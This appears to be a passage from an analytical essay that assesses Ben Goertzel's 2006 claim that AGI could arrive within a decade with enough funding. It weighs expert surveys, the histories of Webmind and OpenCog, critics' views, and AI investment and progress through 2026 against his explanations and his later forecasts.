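The survey also covered the step from AGI to a Singularity, which Goertzel had expected within the same decade. The median respondent gave a 10 percent chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at all tasks within two years of reaching high-level machine intelligence, and a 20 percent chance of explosive technological progress in that time. By these estimates, an AGI in 2016 would probably not have led to a Singularity within two years.

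The US National Science and Technology Council, which advises the president, came to a similar view in October 2016. It saw a "broad chasm" between narrow and general AI and agreed with what it took to be the consensus of experts in industry, that general AI was at least decades away. Because the council was summarizing other people's opinions, its view adds little independent evidence, but it shows the official view in Washington near the end of Goertzel's decade.

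Goertzel's own colleagues, surveyed at AGI-09, were more hopeful about dates than any of these groups, and most expected AGI fairly soon. But they disagreed with him about money. Most did not expect funding of $100 billion a year to bring large benefits, and several thought it would slow the work by drawing researchers into administration. Several preferred modest grants for many groups to a single crash programme like the Manhattan Project. Their doubts deserve some weight because they stood to gain from the money, and those doubts contradict the comparison on which Goertzel had based his ten years.

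### Copying the brain and training neural networks

While arguing for his own route to AI, Goertzel said that copying the human brain in software would not work within ten years, and he was right. In 2015 the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate brain tissue in detail, published a model of about 31,000 neurons from a rat's cortex. A human brain has about 86 billion. Biologists had mapped the wiring of a worm with only 302 neurons by 1986, but by 2016 nobody had a complete working copy of it in software. The prediction counts in his favour, though few people expected otherwise.

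The claim doesn't cover machines that only borrow ideas from the brain, an approach that had produced DeepMind's AlphaGo by July 2016. In messages that month, Goertzel described DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis as a believer in "loose brain emulation", and another co-founder, Shane Legg, as favouring a mixture of that and a more mathematical approach. He said this was why they took little interest in OpenCog.

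His other judgement was that neural networks were a weak route to AGI. It appears only in the text he wrote in 2010, so it should not count for or against the 2006 talk. By 2016 it had proved a poor guide to which methods would make progress. AlphaGo, Microsoft's speech system and Google's translator all depended on neural networks. Deep learning also cut the best program's error rate in a well-known photo-labelling contest from 26 percent in 2011 to 3.5 percent in 2015, below the human rate of about 5 percent.

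In 2010, a researcher who judged neural networks by their earlier results could easily have underrated them. Xiong and colleagues remark that the basic network designs behind their system had been around for a long time and had only recently come to dominate speech recognition. Larger data sets and faster chips made much of the difference. Goertzel could still say in 2016 that he had been talking about general intelligence, which neither neural networks nor OpenCog had achieved. On every task where anyone could measure the two approaches that year, neural networks were far ahead.

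## How Goertzel explained the miss, and how well the explanation holds

Goertzel explained the miss by saying that nobody paid for the work. His 2008 comment shows that he had this explanation ready long before the deadline, but it also makes his estimate for OpenCog very hard to refute. He would have doubted the design only if the estimate had been wrong by a factor of ten, and ten times his three to ten years is 30 to 100 years. Even if the money had arrived in 2008, he would have had no reason to doubt the design before 2038.

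### His answers since 2016

In February 2019 Goertzel discussed OpenCog's record with Matt Mahoney, a programmer known for his work on data compression, in a mailing-list exchange titled *The future of AGI*. He conceded that the project had attracted less funding and progressed more slowly than he had hoped, but he still thought the architecture was sound. He pointed out that neural networks had also lacked funding in the 1960s and early 1970s, and that they succeeded once the money and hardware became available.

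In 2020 someone asked Goertzel about the OpenCog roadmap, which had scheduled human-level AGI for 2019 to 2021. He blamed a lack of money, saying that a 2016 donation drive had failed while rivals had spent huge sums on methods he considered flawed. That answer has little bearing on the Helsinki talk, because it concerned the roadmap and even large donations in 2016 would have come too late for a deadline that year.

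Goertzel discussed the talks in the first half of 2026 in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, a debate on Shapira's podcast. Shapira suggested that Goertzel had been about a decade early in 2007, when he gave the sequel to the Helsinki talk. Goertzel replied that he had given a few talks around then called "Human Level AGI in 10 Years If We Really, Really Try". He said the species "certainly didn't" try, and that those who controlled the resources only started after ChatGPT appeared. He had misremembered the title in a way that helps him, because human-level AGI is a more modest forecast than a positive Singularity. He also said his point had been that people should be trying, which supports reading the talk as a call to action.

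Shapira accepted that more effort might have saved a few years, but he asked how Kurzweil had known that people would try just hard enough to get there by 2029. Goertzel answered that Kurzweil's curves already reflected investors' habit of putting a lot of money into a technology only after it has proved itself. That answer is reasonable, but it suggests that society was never going to meet the Helsinki condition. A listener in 2006 who wanted to know what would actually happen would have done better with Kurzweil's date.

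### Webmind and the doubts about money

Goertzel's team never had the budget he specified, which is the best evidence for his explanation. The experiment he wanted never took place. But the missing budget is little evidence of how the experiment would have turned out, and Webmind is some reason to doubt that it would have succeeded.

Webmind's design was a large collection of software agents spread across the internet, each handling one kind of intelligent processing. Goertzel expected general intelligence to emerge from their cooperation. If all 45 of his AGI researchers had worked there from 1998 to 2001, they would have put in about 135 person-years, compared with 165 for the team he asked for in 2010 (33 people for five years). The true figure for Webmind was probably well below 135, since start-ups hire gradually, but it was a substantial attempt.

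Goertzel has two replies. The first is that Webmind also ran out of money. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 3*, a podcast interview from about 2019, he recalls good prototypes and a business that failed in the dot-com crash of 2001. The second reply is about hardware. In a 2025 interview, Digital Disruption's *Godfather of AGI on Why Big Tech Innovation Is Over*, he disagreed with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who had thought an early-1990s personal computer could support human-level intelligence. Goertzel said that those machines had only megabytes of memory and that AGI needs a certain amount of scale. This helps to excuse Webmind, but it also means that a well-paid team can fail because its computers aren't powerful enough. He had to assume that hardware was no longer a problem by 2006, and in 2010 he wrote that existing computers were good enough.

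Peter Voss, another entrepreneur in the small AGI field, ran a comparable experiment for much longer. Benjamin (2019), in *The future of AGI*, quotes a message in which Voss says his project had taken 17 years, about $10 million and some 150 person-years of work. It had produced a commercial system for conversation and a company of about 100 people, but no AGI. Voss still thought $100 million could go a long way towards a working prototype, and that DeepMind had made poor use of two or three times as much because it lacked a proper theory of intelligence. Goertzel would probably say that Voss had the wrong design, but Voss's record is a reason not to assume that 150 person-years of focused work gets a team most of the way to AGI.

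The AGI-09 survey raises a different doubt, because most of the specialists expected little from massive funding. Many told Goertzel and his colleagues that progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated researchers. One argued that each generation of tools has to mature before anyone can build the next, even in a crash programme. Several mentioned well-funded projects that had followed a single approach and failed, including Japan's Fifth Generation computer project of the 1980s.

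Goertzel and his co-authors did not try to rebut these doubts in the article. They count against the national effort he called for in Helsinki, but much less against his explanation for OpenCog. The survey question was about $100 billion a year, 20,000 times the $5 million a year he wanted in 2010. A specialist who preferred modest grants to many groups could have given him one without contradiction.

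### OpenCog's faults

Mahoney's criticism was about the software. He had asked Linas Vepstas, one of OpenCog's original developers, about the project's future, and Vepstas answered with a blog post in January 2019. As Mahoney summarised it, the post compared AGI research to astronomy: anyone can look at the sky through binoculars, but important discoveries take something like the Hubble telescope. That is close to Goertzel's own explanation. Mahoney listed more specific faults:

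- OpenCog's vision system, and a program called MOSES that evolved small programs to fit data, never ran on hardware powerful enough for anything beyond toy problems.
- Its language component relied on hand-written rules, which broke easily, and had no effective way to learn from ordinary text.
- AtomSpace, the shared store of knowledge that was supposed to tie the parts together, worked poorly when spread across many computers, and the developers never achieved the integration.

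The complaint about hardware is partly about money, so it supports Goertzel's explanation. The complaint about language doesn't, because more computers would not have helped hand-written rules handle sentences their writers had not foreseen. Goertzel replied that the ideas remained sound and that a team at SingularityNET, his newer organisation, was working on scaling, but he did not specifically defend the language component. Vepstas told Mahoney they seemed to be "on the same wavelength", but later added that he wasn't pessimistic and was certain that researchers could do better than neural networks.

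The project has since abandoned much of what Mahoney criticised. In May 2026, OpenCog's GitHub page listed the language component, MOSES, the logic engine and the attention system among its "fossils", experiments that were educational but "turned out to be unworkable". The page gives Vepstas as the contact, so that judgment may be his. In 2010 Goertzel wrote that all the parts of his design were very likely to work roughly as expected. The project has kept AtomSpace, and volunteers are still adapting MOSES to run on it.

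Goertzel has moved to a successor called Hyperon, which still combines logic, evolutionary learning and neural networks, so he has dropped much of the old software but kept the ideas. He also told Digital Disruption that he had spent much of the previous three years building infrastructure to run such methods at scale, which suggests that Mahoney was right, at least about scaling.

The comparison with neural networks, which did look unpromising for decades, is the best part of Goertzel's reply. But plenty of other neglected ideas stayed neglected because they didn't work. Neural networks also produced strong results before they attracted large investments. The program that set off the deep learning boom in 2012 was trained on two graphics cards made for video games. OpenCog had no comparable result to show investors. Goertzel understood this in 2010, when he wrote that the project needed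 an "AGI Sputnik", a demonstration striking enough to attract funders, and that it was hard to build one without funding.

### What the money bought in the 2020s

Society eventually made an effort on the scale Goertzel had asked for. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together plan up to about $740 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to company figures in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (Fortune, October 2026). Much of it is for AI data centres. Adjusted for inflation, the total is more than four times what the United States was spending each year on the Iraq war when Goertzel spoke in Helsinki.

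AI progress has been very fast. Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, and found that expert forecasters, AI researchers and the public had all expected too little progress. Only the heads of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves open since 1991 (*Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*).

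Some people in the industry now say that AGI has arrived. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), from the AGI Society, which Goertzel leads, examines such claims about GPT-6 Astra by Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Neither man had specified a definition or a test. The model scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3, which puts a program in unfamiliar environments and leaves it to work out the goals and rules. It scored 99.9 percent when the software around it preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. Doing well on this test matches Goertzel's idea of general intelligence much better than winning at Go does. But Epoch AI found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that none of six recent models met the standard it expects of its own employees on any task drawn from its work.

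The specialists at AGI-09 now look too pessimistic about money. Companies spent vast sums on AI, mostly on one family of methods, and capabilities rose quickly, much as the Helsinki argument implied. But Goertzel had dismissed those methods. Around 2019 he told The Jim Rutt Show that he expected deep neural networks in their existing form to stop making much progress, and that combining them with logic would become important within three or four years. In 2020 he said that scaling them up would not lead to AGI. The 2019 forecast now looks wrong, and the 2020 claim is still disputed, although the networks have advanced much further than he expected.

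Goertzel argues that today's products have moved towards his view. He pointed out to Shapira that mathematical systems combine a language model with a program that checks proofs, and that about 600,000 lines of leaked code for Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, contained a great deal of what he called neural-symbolic "hackery". This is a fair point against the view that scale alone is enough, but it is weaker support for OpenCog. The neural network still has to come up with a good argument for the proof checker to accept, whereas in Goertzel's design the network would have been one component among several.

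The 2020s are an imperfect test of his explanation because his own design still lacked such budgets, and nobody knows how well Hyperon would work with a thousandth of Amazon's. His token sale in December 2017 raised more than the $25 million he had asked for in 2010, but SingularityNET was also building an online marketplace for AI services, and it isn't clear how much of the money reached OpenCog.

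Chips and data improved as well, which makes it hard to say what the same money would have bought in 2006. If computing halves in price every two years, it becomes about 90 times cheaper over the 13 years between the Helsinki deadline and 2029, the date Goertzel now favours for AGI. At that rate, a computer that will cost $10 million in 2029 would have cost about $900 million in 2016. A government could have afforded one, so more money could have made up for some of the wait. But researchers learn from thousands of failed experiments, and at those prices they could have run far fewer. The web also held much less text and video for training AI systems.

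Goertzel answers that a serious effort could have improved the chips too. He told Shapira that people could have done much better in 1995 if they had really tried. That may be true, but he also attributes Kurzweil's success with the 2029 date to steady growth in computing power. The more AGI depends on that growth, the harder it is to believe that a programme starting in 2006 could have brought AGI forward by 13 years.

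### His later dates

| When he gave the forecast | When he expected human-level AI |
| --- | --- |
| 2013 | By 2025 |
| About 2016 | 2025 to 2030 |
| About 2019 | Five to 30 years away |
| Early 2024 | Probably by 2030, possibly 2027 |
| 2025 | 2029, give or take two or three years |
| January 2026 | 2027 or 2028 |
| First half of 2026 | 2029, with a range of 2027 to 2032 |

By his own judgement, the 2013 forecast missed. In 2025 he said that the language-model tools he used in his research were "not remotely AGI". But the miss was modest. His central date moved about four years later over thirteen years, so it would be unfair to say he always puts AGI ten years away. The new date, 2029, is also when his twenty-year forecast from 2009 ended, which fits his claim that he had long agreed with Kurzweil about the date.

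His date has stayed stable, but his reasons for it are less impressive. *Is the AI Singularity Coming?* (2024), on the NESS site, identifies three in a talk he gave that year: the rapid growth of narrow AI, Kurzweil's trends and his own work on Hyperon. The first two largely overlap. Against the third, the article argues that connecting many narrow systems might produce only narrow systems working side by side. Goertzel also acknowledged that AGI might need a quantum computer with a million qubits, which nobody could build at the time. By 2025 he was taking Kurzweil's estimate and adding a margin of error, so his date should not count as an independent forecast.

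Goertzel sees a definite but limited role for language models. He told Digital Disruption that they could be components of AGI but were not the "golden path" to it. In 2026 he described them to Shapira as a "knowledge oracle" that a different kind of system could consult. He thinks they lack creativity, reliable memory and a grasp of how words relate to the real world, and that they should keep learning in use instead of staying frozen after training. In *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network*, he argues that ten times the computing power for training now improves benchmark results only about twofold, and that scaling may never fix the models' weak grasp of the real world. In Electronic Specifier's *Nine predictions for AI in 2026, from the father of AGI* (January 2026), he called AGI that year "possible, not probable" and suggested that it would probably come from something other than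 larger language models, such as Hyperon.

Goertzel estimated in 2025 that these models let him prototype research ideas 20 to 50 times faster. If that is even roughly right, a small team can now attempt work for which he once wanted dozens of programmers, and a shortage of staff will be a weaker excuse for any future delay. He also agrees that humanity is now really trying. Ten years from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is late 2032, at the far edge of his current range. If there is still no AGI by then, he will need an explanation other than society's lack of effort.
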